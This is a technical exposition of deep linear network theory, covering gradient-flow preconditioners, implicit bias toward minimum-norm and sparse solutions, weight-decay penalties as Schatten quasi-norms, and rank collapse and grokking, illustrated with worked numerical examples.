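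At δ = 0 every hidden layer has rank one, and with u = β/‖β‖ the sum reduces to

M = ‖β‖^(2−2/L) (I + (L−1) uuᵀ).

M then multiplies the part of the gradient across β by ‖β‖^(2−2/L), and the part along β by L times as much.

With imbalance, W_1ᵀW_1 still has only two distinct eigenvalues, ‖a‖² − δ along u and −δ across it. In the directions across u the sum is a geometric series, and the whole expression collapses to

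M = (‖a‖² − δ)^(L−1) I + (L−1) ‖a‖² (‖a‖² − δ)^(L−2) uuᵀ.

In the three-layer example with a = (√3, 0), W_1 = W_2 = diag(2, 1) and δ = −1, the original formula gives M = diag(16, 1) + 3 · (diag(4, 1) + 4I) = diag(40, 16). Its eigenvalues are 40 along β and 16 perpendicular to it, which match the collapsed form. A balanced network with the same β would have eigenvalues of about 39.6 and 13.2.

β and δ determine ‖a‖², and therefore M, so the equation for β is self-contained. This does not hold for every initialisation. *Intrinsic training dynamics of deep neural networks* (2025) extends the balanced case to a larger family, called relaxed balanced initialisations, and proves that in certain configurations these are the only initialisations for which the preconditioner is a function of the end-to-end map.

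### A growing step size and a push along β

Arora, Cohen and Hazan interpret the balanced formula as a combination of two familiar optimisation methods. The factor ‖β‖^(2−2/L) acts as an adaptive step size, small near the origin and larger as β grows. The term (L−1)uuᵀ resembles momentum, which adds a share of past steps to the current one. If training starts near zero, β is roughly the sum of all past steps, so an extra push along β favours the direction taken so far. If a gradient step would shorten β, the same term shortens it faster.

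Near the origin, the step size shrinks quickly with depth. For ‖β‖ = 0.01, the factor is 0.01 at L = 2, about 0.002 at L = 3 and 0.0006 at L = 5. For ‖β‖ = 10, the factor grows with depth, from 10 at L = 2 to about 22 at L = 3 and about 40 at L = 5.

Arora and colleagues tested the equation on a regression task with 2,565 examples and 128 features from gas sensors. They trained networks of two and three layers from small random weights, and compared them with a single layer whose gradient they multiplied by the balanced M. The loss curves nearly coincided, although the random start was only approximately balanced. Hidden layers of width 1 and width 100 gave similar curves, as expected, since the width does not appear in the equation.

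With the best learning rate for each model, the deeper networks trained slightly slower than a single layer on squared error, but much faster when the loss was the fourth power of the error. *Lecture Notes on Linear Neural Networks* (2024) explains that a single layer is slow on such a loss because it needs a small step size to avoid diverging at the start, and then makes little progress once the loss flattens. In a deep network, the step size grows with β, which partly makes up for this. Squared error has the same curvature everywhere, so there is much less to gain from a growing step size.

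On the fourth-power loss, the three-layer network also trained faster than a single layer using AdaGrad or AdaDelta, two methods that adapt the step size explicitly, but a single layer using Adam was considerably faster. Too much depth slowed training when the weights started small and random. A four-layer network took about 65,000 iterations to make visible progress, and an eight-layer network had made none after 100,000. Both progressed immediately when the layers started near the identity matrix.

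No penalty added to the single-layer loss can reproduce this motion. If M g were the gradient of some function, its integral around every closed path would be zero. Arora and colleagues take a constant gradient of length one and a path made of two straight segments and two half-circles, with inner radius r and outer radius R. The integral is

(2L/(3 − 2/L) − 2)(R^(3−2/L) − r^(3−2/L)).

For three layers the first bracket is 4/7, so the integral is not zero. For two layers it is zero, and the theorem needs further assumptions about the loss. For more than two layers, the theorem requires only that the gradient is nonzero at β = 0 and continuous nearby, so that it is almost constant on a small enough path.

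### The smallest sum of squares at every depth

Under isotropic imbalance, M is a multiple of I plus a multiple of uuᵀ, so the velocity of β is a multiple of g plus a multiple of β. The gradient g = Xᵀ(Xβ − y) is a weighted sum of the training inputs, so β stays in the span of the training inputs and β(0). If β(0) = 0, β is always a weighted sum of the training inputs.

Only one interpolating solution β is a linear combination of the training inputs, and it has the smallest sum of squares. Any other interpolating solution is β + v for some nonzero v with Xv = 0. Such a v is perpendicular to every training input and hence to β, so ‖β + v‖² = ‖β‖² + ‖v‖² by Pythagoras. This argument does not depend on depth. For the single example x = (2, 1) with target 2, a two-layer network and a fifty-layer network both end at (0.8, 0.4) if they fit the example, rather than at the sparse solution (1, 0).

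A fully balanced network cannot use this start, because at β = 0 all its weights are zero and training never changes them. The orthogonal start, with a = 0 and hidden layers of scale α, works because the eigenvalues of M never fall below α^(2L−2). If the training inputs are linearly independent, the loss therefore falls at least exponentially fast, and the network reaches an interpolating solution. But the guaranteed rate can be tiny. With α = 0.1, it contains the factor 0.01 for two layers and 10⁻⁸ for five.

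Geometry also rules out a preference for sparsity here. Whether a vector is sparse depends on the coordinate axes, but M is built only from I and β, without reference to any axes. If we rotate all the inputs, the whole path from β(0) = 0 rotates with them, and the solution keeps its length. The solution with the smallest sum of absolute values can change length under rotation. For x = (2, 1) it is (1, 0), with length 1, but rotating the input to (√5, 0) changes it to about (0.89, 0).

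The starting weights can break this symmetry, but the network then favours the inputs that its first layer initially amplifies, whether or not the result is sparse. If two layers start with a = 0 and W_1 = κ · diag(2, 1), where κ is large, then M stays close to κ² · diag(4, 1) throughout training. As a result, β moves in the direction (8, 1) instead of (2, 1). On the same example, it ends near the almost sparse solution (0.94, 0.12), but if W_1 starts at κ · diag(1, 2), it ends near (0.5, 1).

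Small starting weights remove this dependence too. In *On the Implicit Bias of Initialization Shape*, Azulay, Moroshko and colleagues (2021) studied two-layer networks with several hidden neurons. They proved that if training converges to a solution that fits the data exactly, that solution approaches the minimum-norm one as the initialisation shrinks to zero. Yun, Krishnan and Mobahi (2020) proved the corresponding result for deep fully connected networks in *A Unifying View on Implicit Bias in Training Linear Neural Networks*. They also trained fully connected, diagonal and convolutional linear networks on one regression task from the same initial coefficients. The paths diverged, so the result depends on how a network multiplies its weights to form its coefficients. Diagonal networks, in which each coefficient is a separate product of weights, can favour sparse solutions.

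### Mirror flow with a changed clock

When β(0) is small but not zero, the limit still depends slightly on β(0), and depth affects how much. Azulay and colleagues calculated this dependence by modifying a standard tool called mirror flow.

In ordinary gradient flow the gradient changes β directly. In mirror flow it changes ∇Φ(β), the gradient of a fixed convex function Φ:

d∇Φ(β)/dt = −g.

Since g is always a weighted sum of the training inputs, the total change in ∇Φ(β) is also a weighted sum of them. This is the condition for the limit to minimise Φ(β) − ∇Φ(β(0))ᵀβ among interpolating solutions. For a single layer, Φ is ½‖β‖², and the limit is the interpolating solution closest to β(0).

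By the chain rule, dβ/dt = −M g is a mirror flow if M⁻¹ is the matrix of second derivatives of some function Φ. No such Φ exists for a balanced network with two or more layers. At L = 2, for example, M⁻¹ has eigenvalue 1/‖β‖ in directions perpendicular to β, so Φ would have to be ‖β‖ up to a linear term. But the second derivative of ‖β‖ along β is zero, while the corresponding eigenvalue of M⁻¹ is 1/(2‖β‖).

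Azulay and colleagues solve this by changing the clock. Multiplying the velocity by a positive number at each moment changes when β reaches each point but not which points it visits. The limit stays the same as long as the new clock does not stop early. It is therefore enough for M⁻¹ to be a positive function of β times a matrix of second derivatives. In the balanced case the function

Φ(β) = (L/(L+1)) ‖β‖^((L+1)/L)

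works, and the equation of motion becomes

d(‖β‖^(1/L) u)/dt = −‖β‖^(1−1/L) g.

The factor on the right rescales time. In a chain with one neuron per hidden layer, this equation is gradient flow for the first layer because, up to sign, ‖β‖^(1/L)u is that layer's weight vector and ‖β‖^(1−1/L) is the product of all the other weights.

Kunin and colleagues use this method to extend the two-layer result of Azulay and colleagues to any depth. In the limit δ → 0, if β never passes through zero and training reaches an interpolating solution, that solution minimises

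(L/(L+1)) ‖β‖^((L+1)/L) − ‖β(0)‖^(1/L) u(0)ᵀβ

among all interpolating solutions. The first term favours a small norm and the second favours the initial direction u(0). As β(0) shrinks to zero the second term disappears, and the first is smallest where ‖β‖ is smallest, whatever the depth.

Their printed proof has a sign error in the inverse of M. The Sherman–Morrison formula, which inverts a matrix after a rank-one change, gives

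M⁻¹ = ‖β‖^(−2+2/L) (I − ((L−1)/L) uuᵀ),

but the proof has a plus sign before the rank-one term. For three layers, I + 2uuᵀ has the eigenvalue 3 along u. The correct inverse has 1/3 there, and the printed one has 5/3. The theorem is unaffected, because the second derivatives of Φ have the minus sign, as does the paper's own two-layer calculation.

The theorem is compatible with the proof that no penalty reproduces the motion of β, because the theorem only describes where the path of β ends, while the proof concerns the whole path.

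Training can effectively violate the condition that β never passes through zero, because β can approach zero and stall there. Suppose a balanced network has one input, its target coefficient is 1, and it starts at β = −0.0001. The step size shrinks to zero as β approaches zero, so β rises toward zero but never crosses it. Arora, Golowich and colleagues exclude such starts from their convergence proof by requiring β(0) to be closer to the target than zero is. With one output, a small random start meets this requirement with probability close to one half.

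### How long a deeper network remembers its start

Suppose the only observation is β_1 = 1, from the input (1, 0), and a balanced network starts at β(0) = (0, 10⁻⁴). The gradient has no second component, so the second component of ‖β‖^(1/L)u never changes. At the end of training,

β_2 ‖β‖^(1/L−1) = (10⁻⁴)^(1/L).

As long as β_2 is small, ‖β‖ is close to 1 and β_2 is close to the right-hand side. The unobserved coefficient stays at 0.0001 with one layer, but ends near 0.01 with two layers, near 0.05 with three, near 0.1 with four and at about 0.43 with ten. Its minimum-norm value is zero.

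The push along β makes the unobserved coefficient grow. At first β points along the second axis and the gradient along the first, so the push is zero. Once β_1 has started to grow, reducing the loss further requires a larger β_1, and the push lengthens the whole vector, including the unobserved coefficient.

This comparison keeps β(0) fixed, so the deeper networks start with larger layers. In a balanced network each layer has norm ‖β(0)‖^(1/L), which is 0.01 for two layers and 0.1 for four. If every layer starts with norm 0.1 instead, β_2 ends near 0.1 at both depths. The initialization therefore affects the deeper network for longer when the initial predictor is held fixed, but not when the initial layer size is.

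The deeper network also learns more slowly at first, even with its larger layers. With two layers, β_1 reaches ½ after about 5 units of gradient-flow time, compared with about 100 for four layers.

### Lazy and rich training

Imbalance weakens the push along β. Under isotropic imbalance the ratio of the two eigenvalues of M is

1 + (L−1) ‖a‖²/(‖a‖² − δ).

This ratio equals L when δ = 0 and approaches 1 as δ becomes more negative. For three layers and ‖β‖ = 1, the ratio is 2.98 at δ = −0.01, 1.64 at δ = −1 and 1.000002 at δ = −100. At δ = −100, M is nearly a constant multiple of I, and β follows almost the same path as in ordinary linear regression.

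Researchers call training lazy if M barely changes and rich if it changes substantially. They usually track the neural tangent kernel, XMXᵀ. Each entry measures how much a gradient step on one example changes the prediction for another.

Networks with a single hidden neuron show a wider range of behaviour, because their imbalance can have either sign. Such a network computes β = aw, where a is a number and w a vector. Its imbalance is δ = a² − ‖w‖², and M = a²I + wwᵀ. If δ is large and positive, M is close to δI and training is lazy. At δ = 0 training is rich. If δ is large and negative, M is close to |δ|uuᵀ, where u is the unit vector along w, so the length of β can change quickly but its direction only slowly. Kunin and colleagues call this delayed rich training. The network first fits the data as well as it can along the initial direction of β, and then β turns at a rate proportional to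 1/|δ|.

A network whose hidden layer is as wide as the input has no such delay when δ is large and negative. Its first layer preserves every input direction, so the readout can fit any target without the first layer changing. With a single neuron, the readout can only rescale w, so w itself has to change direction to fit the target.

When the data leave some directions undetermined, the turn may never happen. Suppose the observation is again β_1 = 1, but a starts at 10⁻⁵ and w at (6, 8). The initial predictor has norm 10⁻⁴, as before. Training raises a to about 1/6 and hardly moves w, so β ends near (1, 1.33). A small initial predictor therefore doesn't guarantee the minimum-norm solution if one of the layers starts large.

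Azulay and colleagues work out the opposite extremes for a single neuron with δ ≥ 0. If both layers start very large, training is lazy, and the limit is the interpolating solution closest to β(0) under a distorted measure of distance. With equal layers, squared distance along β(0) counts half as much as squared distance perpendicular to it. If the readout is much larger than w, the distortion disappears.

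If the starting weights shrink to zero instead, M changes greatly during training, but the learned solution approaches the minimum-norm solution. Lazy training from β = 0 with M proportional to I would reach the same solution. Azulay and colleagues therefore consider the word "rich" misleading for fully connected networks and propose "anti-NTK regime", after the neural tangent kernel. In a two-layer diagonal network, shrinking the starting weights to zero gives the solution with the smallest sum of absolute values.

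## The penalty that weight decay places on the product of layers

The sum of squared weights that weight decay penalises depends on how the layers factor the end-to-end map W, but the predictions do not. At the minimum of the penalised loss the network must therefore use the cheapest factorisation of W, because any other could be exchanged for it at a lower penalty. The cost of that factorisation is the representation cost of W:

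R_L(W) = min Σ_l ‖W_l‖_F² over all layers with W_L ⋯ W_1 = W.

Minimising ℓ(W_L ⋯ W_1) + (λ/2) Σ‖W_l‖_F² over the layers gives the same end-to-end maps as minimising ℓ(W) + (λ/2) R_L(W) over W. In the second form, weight decay is a penalty on the end-to-end map W, and depth affects the objective only through R_L.

For fully connected layers, Dai, Karzand and Srebro (2021), in *Representation Costs of Linear Neural Networks*, give the cost in closed form:

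R_L(W) = L Σ_i σ_i^(2/L),

where the σ_i are the singular values of W and no hidden layer is narrower than both the input and the output. The sum is a power of a Schatten quasi-norm. The Schatten-p quasi-norm of a matrix is (Σσ_i^p)^(1/p), which is the Frobenius norm at p = 2 and the nuclear norm at p = 1. Here p = 2/L, so more layers mean a smaller p.

### The cheapest factorisation

The proof first bounds the cost from below and then finds a factorisation that reaches the bound. It starts from a theorem of Horn: for every k, the product of the k largest singular values of W_L ⋯ W_1 is at most the product of the k largest singular values of all the factors. This implies, for every p > 0,

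Σ_i σ_i(W)^p ≤ Σ_i σ_i(W_L)^p ⋯ σ_i(W_1)^p.

Set p = 2/L and apply Hölder's inequality for sums to the right side. Each layer then contributes (Σ_i σ_i(W_l)²)^(1/L), which is ‖W_l‖_F^(2/L). The result is Hölder's inequality for Schatten norms, raised to the power 2/L:

Σ_i σ_i(W)^(2/L) ≤ (‖W_L‖_F² ⋯ ‖W_1‖_F²)^(1/L).

The right side is the geometric mean of the L squared norms, which never exceeds their arithmetic mean (1/L) Σ‖W_l‖_F². Multiplying by L gives the lower bound.

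The balanced factorisation attains the minimum penalty. As in the balanced initialisation described earlier, each layer gets the factor Σ^(1/L) from W = UΣVᵀ, padded with zeros where the widths require it. Each of the L layers then has squared norm Σ_i σ_i^(2/L), so the total is L Σ_i σ_i^(2/L). For example, three layers with one weight each can produce 8 as 2 · 2 · 2, with a penalty of 12, or as 8 · 1 · 1, with a penalty of 66. The formula gives 3 · 8^(2/3) = 12.

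Depth changes which matrices weight decay favours. With a single layer, the penalty is 2 for a matrix with singular values (1, 1) and 4 for one with singular values (2, 0), so weight decay favours the matrix with equal singular values. With two layers, both penalties are 4. With four layers, the penalties are 8 and 5.66, so weight decay favours the second matrix, which has rank one.

That comparison holds the sum of the singular values fixed, but a low-rank matrix that fits the data may need much larger entries. *Implicit Bias of SGD in L2-Regularized Linear DNNs* (Wang and Jacot, 2024) uses a completion problem of this kind. The known entries of a 2 × 2 matrix are 1 and 1 on the diagonal and a small number ε below it, so the matrix has rank one only if the remaining entry is 1/ε. For ε = 0.25, the rank-one completion has a single nonzero singular value, 4.25.Itting the remaining entry to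 0.25 instead gives a rank-two matrix with singular values 1.25 and 0.75. With three layers, the penalty is 7.87 for the rank-one completion and 5.96 for this rank-two one. A rank-two completion has the lowest penalty up to four layers, and the rank-one completion has the lowest from five layers on. For smaller ε, the switch to rank one requires more layers.

### How the architecture changes the penalty

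With one output, W is a single row whose only singular value is ‖β‖, and the penalty is L‖β‖^(2/L). This penalty increases with ‖β‖ at every depth, so among predictors that fit the data exactly, a fully connected network with weight decay selects the one with the smallest ‖β‖. Training from very small weights without weight decay finds the same solution.

In a diagonal network, each coefficient β_i is the product of its own L scalars. Applying the inequality of arithmetic and geometric means to each coefficient separately gives a smallest possible penalty of L Σ|β_i|^(2/L). At L = 2 this is twice the sum of absolute values, the standard penalty for making coefficients sparse.

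Convolutional layers slide one filter along the input, and here the filter wraps around at the end. The Fourier transform turns this operation into a separate multiplication at each frequency, so the network is diagonal in Fourier coordinates. If the filters are as wide as the input and are scaled as in Dai and colleagues' work, the smallest weight decay penalty for a predictor β is L Σ|β̂_i|^(2/L), where β̂ is the Fourier transform of β. Weight decay therefore favours predictors with few frequencies.

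In the earlier example, x = (2, 1) with target 2, the fit with the smallest penalty depends on the architecture. It is (0.8, 0.4) for the fully connected network, (1, 0) for the diagonal network, and (2/3, 2/3) for the convolutional network. With two inputs, the Fourier coefficients are (β_1 + β_2)/√2 and (β_1 − β_2)/√2, so the second coefficient of the convolutional fit is zero. Each fit is the same for every L ≥ 2.

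Dai and colleagues extend the formulas to several outputs. If the hidden layers are diagonal and the last layer is full, the penalty is L times a sum over the inputs, where each term is the length of that input's column in W, raised to the power 2/L. Such a network tends to drop an input for all outputs at once.

A network's architecture limits which penalties it can induce. A linear network whose paths all have the same length and whose weights are not shared can induce an ℓp quasi-norm only if 2/p is a whole number. No such network induces the elastic net, which adds a multiple of the ordinary length of β to the sum of its absolute values. Residual networks add the outputs of paths of different lengths, and their penalty behaves like that of the shortest path for small predictors and that of the longest path for large ones. For example, suppose a coefficient can come from a single weight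 or from a product of two. A coefficient of 0.01 has a smaller penalty through the single weight (0.0001) than through the product (0.02), while a coefficient of 100 has a smaller penalty through the product (200) than through the single weight (10,000).

The exponent 2/L also appears outside linear networks. In *Representation Costs in Data Science*, Ongie and Parhi (2026) prove that when the penalty leaves out the constant terms, multiplying the function a fully connected rectifier network represents by c > 0 multiplies its representation cost by c^(2/L). The same exponent appears in classification problems that maximise a margin. *The Role of Linear Layers in Nonlinear Interpolating Networks* (Ongie and Willett, 2022) studies the cost when linear layers are combined with a rectifier layer.

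### Very deep networks and the rank

As L grows, σ^(2/L) approaches 1 for every positive σ and stays at 0 for σ = 0, so R_L(W)/L approaches the rank. Jacot (2023), in *Bottleneck Structure in Learned Features*, works out the next terms by expanding σ^(2/L) = exp((2/L) log σ):

R_L(W) = L · rank(W) + 2 Σ log σ_i + (2/L) Σ (log σ_i)² + O(1/L²),

with the sums over the nonzero singular values. The second term is twice the logarithm of their product. For a very deep network, weight decay thus puts rank first and, among matrices of equal rank, favours a small product of singular values. For singular values (2, 0) and four layers, the three terms add up to 5.63, close to the exact 5.66.

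The expansion is accurate only if |log σ| is small compared with L/2, and the singular values that matter most for effective rank often violate this condition. With ten layers, the penalty is 10 for a singular value of 1 but only 1.58 for one of 0.0001, although each adds one to the rank. Weight decay at practical depths therefore penalises tiny singular values much less than a rank penalty would.

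Depth also strengthens the penalty as a whole, because the leading term is proportional to L. Jacot trained nonlinear networks of different depths with the same λ on synthetic data built to have an optimal rank of two. Deeper networks ended with lower rank, and training failed beyond 25 layers, leaving all parameters at zero. Ongie and Parhi divide the penalty by L, which removes this growth and makes depths easier to compare.

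### Zero becomes a local minimum

The first drawback of the bias toward low rank is that the penalty is not convex in W for L ≥ 3. At L = 2 the penalty is twice the nuclear norm, which is convex. With four layers, diag(1, 0) and diag(0, 1) each have a penalty of 4, but their midpoint diag(½, ½) has a penalty of 5.66.

The problem is clearest with one weight per layer and a single target m. The penalised loss is

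½(m − w_L ⋯ w_1)² + (λ/2) Σ w_l².

Near the origin, the loss with weight decay is approximately ½m² − m w_1 ⋯ w_L + (λ/2) Σ w_l². With two layers, the product and the penalty are both second order, and the origin is a minimum only if |m| ≤ λ, in which case it is the global minimum. With three or more layers, the product is of higher order than the penalty, so the penalty dominates close to the origin, and the origin is a local minimum for every target m and every positive λ.

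With weight decay, the origin is either a saddle or the global minimum when the network has one hidden layer, and it is always a local minimum when there are two or more. *Exact Solutions of a Deep Linear Network* (Ziyin, Li and Meng, 2022) proves this for networks of any width with one output, including those with random noise in the hidden layers. Without weight decay, every local minimum of a deep linear network trained on squared error is global, so the penalty creates the non-global ones.

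How far this trap reaches depends on L. If all weights are equal to w, the penalised loss is stationary at w = 0 and wherever

w^(L−2) (m − w^L) = λ.

For three layers with m = 1 and λ = 0.1, the solutions are about 0.10 and 0.96. The larger is the good minimum, where the penalised loss is 0.145, compared with 0.5 at the origin. The smaller is the crest between the origin and that minimum. If the weights start equal and below the crest, gradient flow shrinks them to zero. The crest lies near 0.32 with four layers and near 0.76 with ten. Small starting weights help to keep layers balanced, but with weight decay and three or more layers they can prevent learning altogether.

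Ziyin and colleagues find the same dependence in wide networks. The trap's radius grows roughly like (λ/s)^(1/(L−2)), where s is the length of the average of input times target. Standard initialisation puts the weights about 1/√width from zero, which can be inside the trap if s is small. They trained nonlinear networks with two hidden layers of width 32 on tasks with different values of s. When s was small, the networks stayed at the zero solution, while linear regression still learned.

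Even when training escapes the trap, the global minimum may be zero. Kamber and Parhi (2026), in *On the Loss Landscape Geometry of Regularized Deep Matrix Factorization*, solve the scalar problem exactly. In terms of the product ρ, twice the penalised loss is

(m − ρ)² + μ|ρ|^q, with q = 2/L and μ = λL,

and for L ≥ 3 the best ρ is zero whenever

|m| < (1 − q/2) (1 − q)^((q−1)/(2−q)) μ^(1/(2−q)).

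For μ = 1, this threshold is about 0.88 with three layers and 0.94 with four. The best ρ also jumps as m passes the threshold. With four layers it jumps from 0 to 0.63, whereas with two layers it rises continuously from 0 once m exceeds ½.

The scalar result carries over to matrices if the data determine every entry of the target. Kamber and Parhi show that the best W has the same singular vectors as the target, so each singular value can be treated as a separate scalar problem. Suppose the target has singular values 3 and 0.8 and μ = 1. Two layers subtract ½ from each and leave (2.5, 0.3), a matrix of rank two. Four layers leave (2.85, 0), which has rank one and keeps more of the large singular value. The deeper penalty is attractive because it removes weak directions without shrinking the strong ones much. If μ is so large that every singular value falls below the threshold, the best W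 is zero.

Experiments in *From the Loss Landscape to Diverse Feature Learning in Neural Networks* (2026) show this pattern in trained networks. Weight decay lowered the rank of the weight matrices, and too much of it collapsed their norms. Networks with moderate decay could generalise better than networks without any.

There can be other local minima between zero and the best solution. *A Complete Loss Landscape Analysis of Regularized Deep Matrix Factorization* (Chen, Jiang and Wang, 2025) classifies every stationary point of this problem. With two layers, each one is a global minimum or a saddle with a direction of downward curvature. With three or more, a local minimum can keep the r largest singular values of the target and set the rest to zero, for several values of r. For example, if the target has singular values 3 and 2 and λ is small, there are local minima that keep both, only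 the 3, or neither. Keeping only the 2 gives a saddle, because rotating that direction toward the stronger one lowers the loss. Except at particular values of λ, gradient descent almost always ends at a local minimum. The rank it ends with depends on where it starts.

### One-way jumps to lower rank

Noise in training can move a network from one of these minima to another. Wang and Jacot study matrix completion with weight decay and at least three layers, trained by stochastic gradient descent on one randomly drawn known entry per step. For each r, they define a region B_r of weights whose layers are bounded, approximately balanced and of approximate rank r or less. For small enough learning rates and suitable tolerances, they prove that training never leaves B_r once inside, so the approximate rank cannot rise back above r. For r ≥ 1, they also prove that training eventually enters B_r from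 any starting point, with probability one.

The rank falls when an unlikely run of draws takes every entry from the same r rows for many steps. The last-layer weights for the other rows then receive no gradient from the data, so weight decay brings them close to zero if the run is long enough. To see why the rank does not rise again, suppose the layers are balanced and W has a small singular value σ. Weight decay shrinks σ at the rate Lλσ, while the data can increase it at a rate at most proportional to σ^(2−2/L). With more than two layers, that exponent is above 1, so the decay exceeds this growth once σ is small enough.

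Such a run is rare. For a matrix with d rows and d columns, the proof guarantees a probability of at least (r/d)^T over T steps, where T is of order 1/(λη), up to logarithms, and η is the learning rate. For d = 2, r = 1, λ = 0.1 and η = 0.2, T is about 50 and the lower bound is about 10⁻¹⁵. The proof also requires an extremely small learning rate, which makes the wait even longer, and Wang and Jacot acknowledge that it can be absurdly long. The argument also doesn't cover the usual practice of shuffling the data and using each entry once per pass, since the whole run would then have to fit into one pass.

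In their experiments, jumps came much sooner at large learning rates. They trained a three-layer network of width 100 on the 2 × 2 problem with ε = 0.25, using λ = 0.1 and a learning rate that started smaller and then increased to η = 0.2. The jump came around step 2,000, when the second singular value dropped to nearly zero. They also copied the network at various times and trained each copy further with λ = 0.001 and η = 0.02, so that it could fit the data closely. Only the copies made after the jump found the rank-one completion, while the earlier ones filled in the missing corner wrongly.

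With ε = 0.1, none of the five three-layer networks jumped during the 5,000 steps of the noisy phase, but all five four-layer networks did. This is consistent with deeper networks being pulled more strongly toward low rank, though the evidence comes from one tiny matrix. The noisy phase also used both a larger learning rate and a penalty 100 times stronger, so these runs don't separate the effect of noise from that of weight decay.

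The jump at ε = 0.25 did not lead to the minimum with the lowest penalised loss. With three layers and a small λ, that loss is higher for the rank-one completion than for the rank-two one, as computed above. Wang and Jacot stress that under their theorem, where training ends up depends on rank, and that models that treat the noise as random shaking toward lower loss do not capture this. The theorem also implies that training eventually enters B_1 and stays there, so the final rank is too low whenever the true rank is above one. A user therefore has to stop training, or reduce the noise, after the rank has fallen far enough and before it falls further.

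### A proposed explanation of grokking

In grokking, a network fits its training examples early but predicts new ones well only much later. Tan, Gai and Zhang (2026), in *Deciphering Two Training Clocks in Grokking via Deep Linear Network Theory*, attribute this delay to the Schatten penalty. They argue that the network fits the labels quickly, and that weight decay then keeps simplifying the end-to-end map long after the training loss has become small.

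They analyse classification with cross-entropy, which falls roughly exponentially as the correct class's lead in score over the other classes grows. If every such lead grows at least linearly in time, the loss reaches a level e after a time of order log(1/e). For the slow phase, they assume that near the final map the gradient's norm is roughly proportional to the remaining gap in penalised loss raised to a power θ, with θ between ½ and 1. The gap then shrinks like t^(−1/(2θ−1)). At θ = ¾, reducing the gap a hundredfold takes ten times as long, while reducing the cross-entropy a hundredfold takes a fixed extra time.

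Both rates follow quickly from the assumptions, but Tan and colleagues do not derive those assumptions from the training of a deep linear network. The two rates also cannot both hold indefinitely in the same run. Weight decay keeps W bounded, so the leads cannot grow linearly forever and the cross-entropy cannot approach zero. The fast phase can therefore last only for a limited time before the slow one begins.

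Another gap is that the analysis of the slow phase applies gradient flow directly to W, with the Schatten penalty added, rather than to the layers. The shrinking force on a singular value σ is proportional to σ^(2/L−1). For L ≥ 3 this force grows without limit as σ approaches zero, and with no opposing gradient σ reaches zero in finite time. In a real network with balanced layers, weight decay removes the same fraction of every singular value per unit of time, so σ decays exponentially and never reaches zero. The two models have the same penalised minima but different speeds, which matters because the explanation is about speed.

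For rectifier networks, the results also require that each training example keep activating the same neurons, so that the network acts as a linear one on those examples. The experiments used a rectifier network that learned addition modulo 113, with weight decay between 0.6 and 1.0. Its stable rank, the squared Frobenius norm divided by the square of the largest singular value, fell late in training, which fits the proposed account. The experiments do not establish that the falling rank caused the better predictions, and Tan and colleagues describe low rank as one of several possible routes to grokking.

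## Sparsity when every coefficient is its own product

Under squared loss, a diagonal network trained from small starting weights reaches sparse solutions even without weight decay. As the starting weights shrink towards zero, a network with two or more layers approaches the interpolating solution with the smallest ℓ1 norm, Σ|β_i|. Depth only changes how small the starting weights must be for training to end near that solution. With more than two layers, training this way does not minimise the weight decay penalty, L Σ|β_i|^(2/L).

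### The growth rate of one coefficient

Most analyses write the coefficients as

β = u^L − v^L,

where u and v are vectors of positive weights and the powers act on each entry separately. This describes a diagonal network in which the L weights behind each term are equal; weights that start equal stay equal during training. The v part is there because u_i cannot cross zero under gradient flow, so u^L alone could never produce a negative coefficient. If every u_i and v_i starts at the same value α, the network also begins at β = 0 without being stuck there.

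*Optimization Insights into Deep Diagonal Linear Networks* (Labarrière, Molinari and colleagues, 2024) does without v by giving each coefficient L separate weights of different sizes. The differences between their squares stay constant during training, so only the weight that starts smallest in magnitude can cross zero. If each coefficient has a single smallest weight, as it almost surely does after random initialization, β follows a mirror flow.

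With g = Xᵀ(Xβ − y) as before, gradient flow gives du_i/dt = −L u_i^(L−1) g_i and dv_i/dt = L v_i^(L−1) g_i. By the chain rule,

dβ_i/dt = −L² (u_i^(2L−2) + v_i^(2L−2)) g_i.

Once one of the two terms dominates, the factor in front of g_i is about L²|β_i|^(2−2/L). Suppose two coefficients of size 1 and 0.01 have the same gradient. With one layer they move equally fast. With two layers the larger one moves 100 times as fast, with three about 460 times, and with four 1,000 times. The large coefficient can therefore fit the data before the small one has moved noticeably, and then the gradient vanishes for both. A balanced fully connected network has a similar factor, ‖β‖^(2−2/L), but it is the same for all coefficients, so it doesn't make any of them move faster than the others.

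### The hyperbolic entropy

At L = 2 the product u_i v_i never changes, because u_i grows at the same relative rate at which v_i shrinks. It stays at α², so u_i² + v_i² = √(β_i² + 4α⁴) and

dβ_i/dt = −4 √(β_i² + 4α⁴) g_i.

Dividing by the root shows that arcsinh(β_i/(2α²)) changes at the rate −4g_i. This is a mirror flow, up to a constant factor in time, and its potential is the integral of arcsinh:

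Φ(β) = Σ [β_i arcsinh(β_i/(2α²)) − √(β_i² + 4α⁴)].

This function is called the hyperbolic entropy. *Kernel and Rich Regimes in Overparametrized Models* (Woodworth, Gunasekar and colleagues, 2020) proved that if gradient flow fits the data, it ends at the interpolating solution with the smallest Φ.

When α is large, arcsinh is nearly linear over the relevant range. Φ is then approximately a constant plus Σβ_i²/(4α²), and training finds the solution with the smallest sum of squares. When α is small, the leading term is log(1/α²) Σ|β_i|, so training favours the solution with the smallest ℓ1 norm. The remaining terms are smaller by a factor of only about log(1/α²), and reducing α from 10⁻³ to 10⁻⁶ only doubles this factor.

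The difference affects how much data the network needs. Woodworth and colleagues consider Gaussian inputs with d coordinates, of which only r affect the target. The solution with the smallest ℓ1 norm and the one with the smallest sum of squares both fit the training data perfectly, but the first needs on the order of r log d examples to predict well, while the second needs on the order of d.

Gradient flow finds the interpolating weights closest to the starting weights when the network has a single layer, but not in general when it has two diagonal layers. Woodworth and colleagues computed the penalty that this rule would imply for two diagonal layers and found that it has the same two limits as the actual penalty but is a different function in between. It would also approach the ℓ1 norm much faster as α shrinks.

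### More layers, same limit

With three or more layers the conserved quantity is u_i^(−(L−2)) + v_i^(−(L−2)). Let z_i be −L(L−2)α^(L−2) times the gradient g_i accumulated over training. Solving the equations for u_i and v_i gives

β_i = α^L [(1 − z_i)^(−L/(L−2)) − (1 + z_i)^(−L/(L−2))].

β_i grows without limit as z_i approaches 1, so z_i always lies between −1 and 1. It is also the derivative of the mirror-flow potential with respect to β_i. For any coefficient much larger than α^L this derivative is close to 1 or −1, which is exactly the derivative of |β_i|. At two layers the corresponding derivative is the arcsinh, which keeps growing with the coefficient. That is why deeper networks imitate the ℓ1 norm so much better at the same starting scale.

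Woodworth and colleagues proved that for every depth L ≥ 2, training approaches the solution with the smallest ℓ1 norm as the starting scale α → 0, and the one with the smallest ℓ2 norm as α → ∞. In their sparse regression simulations, deeper networks recovered the true predictor from larger starting scales than shallower ones did.

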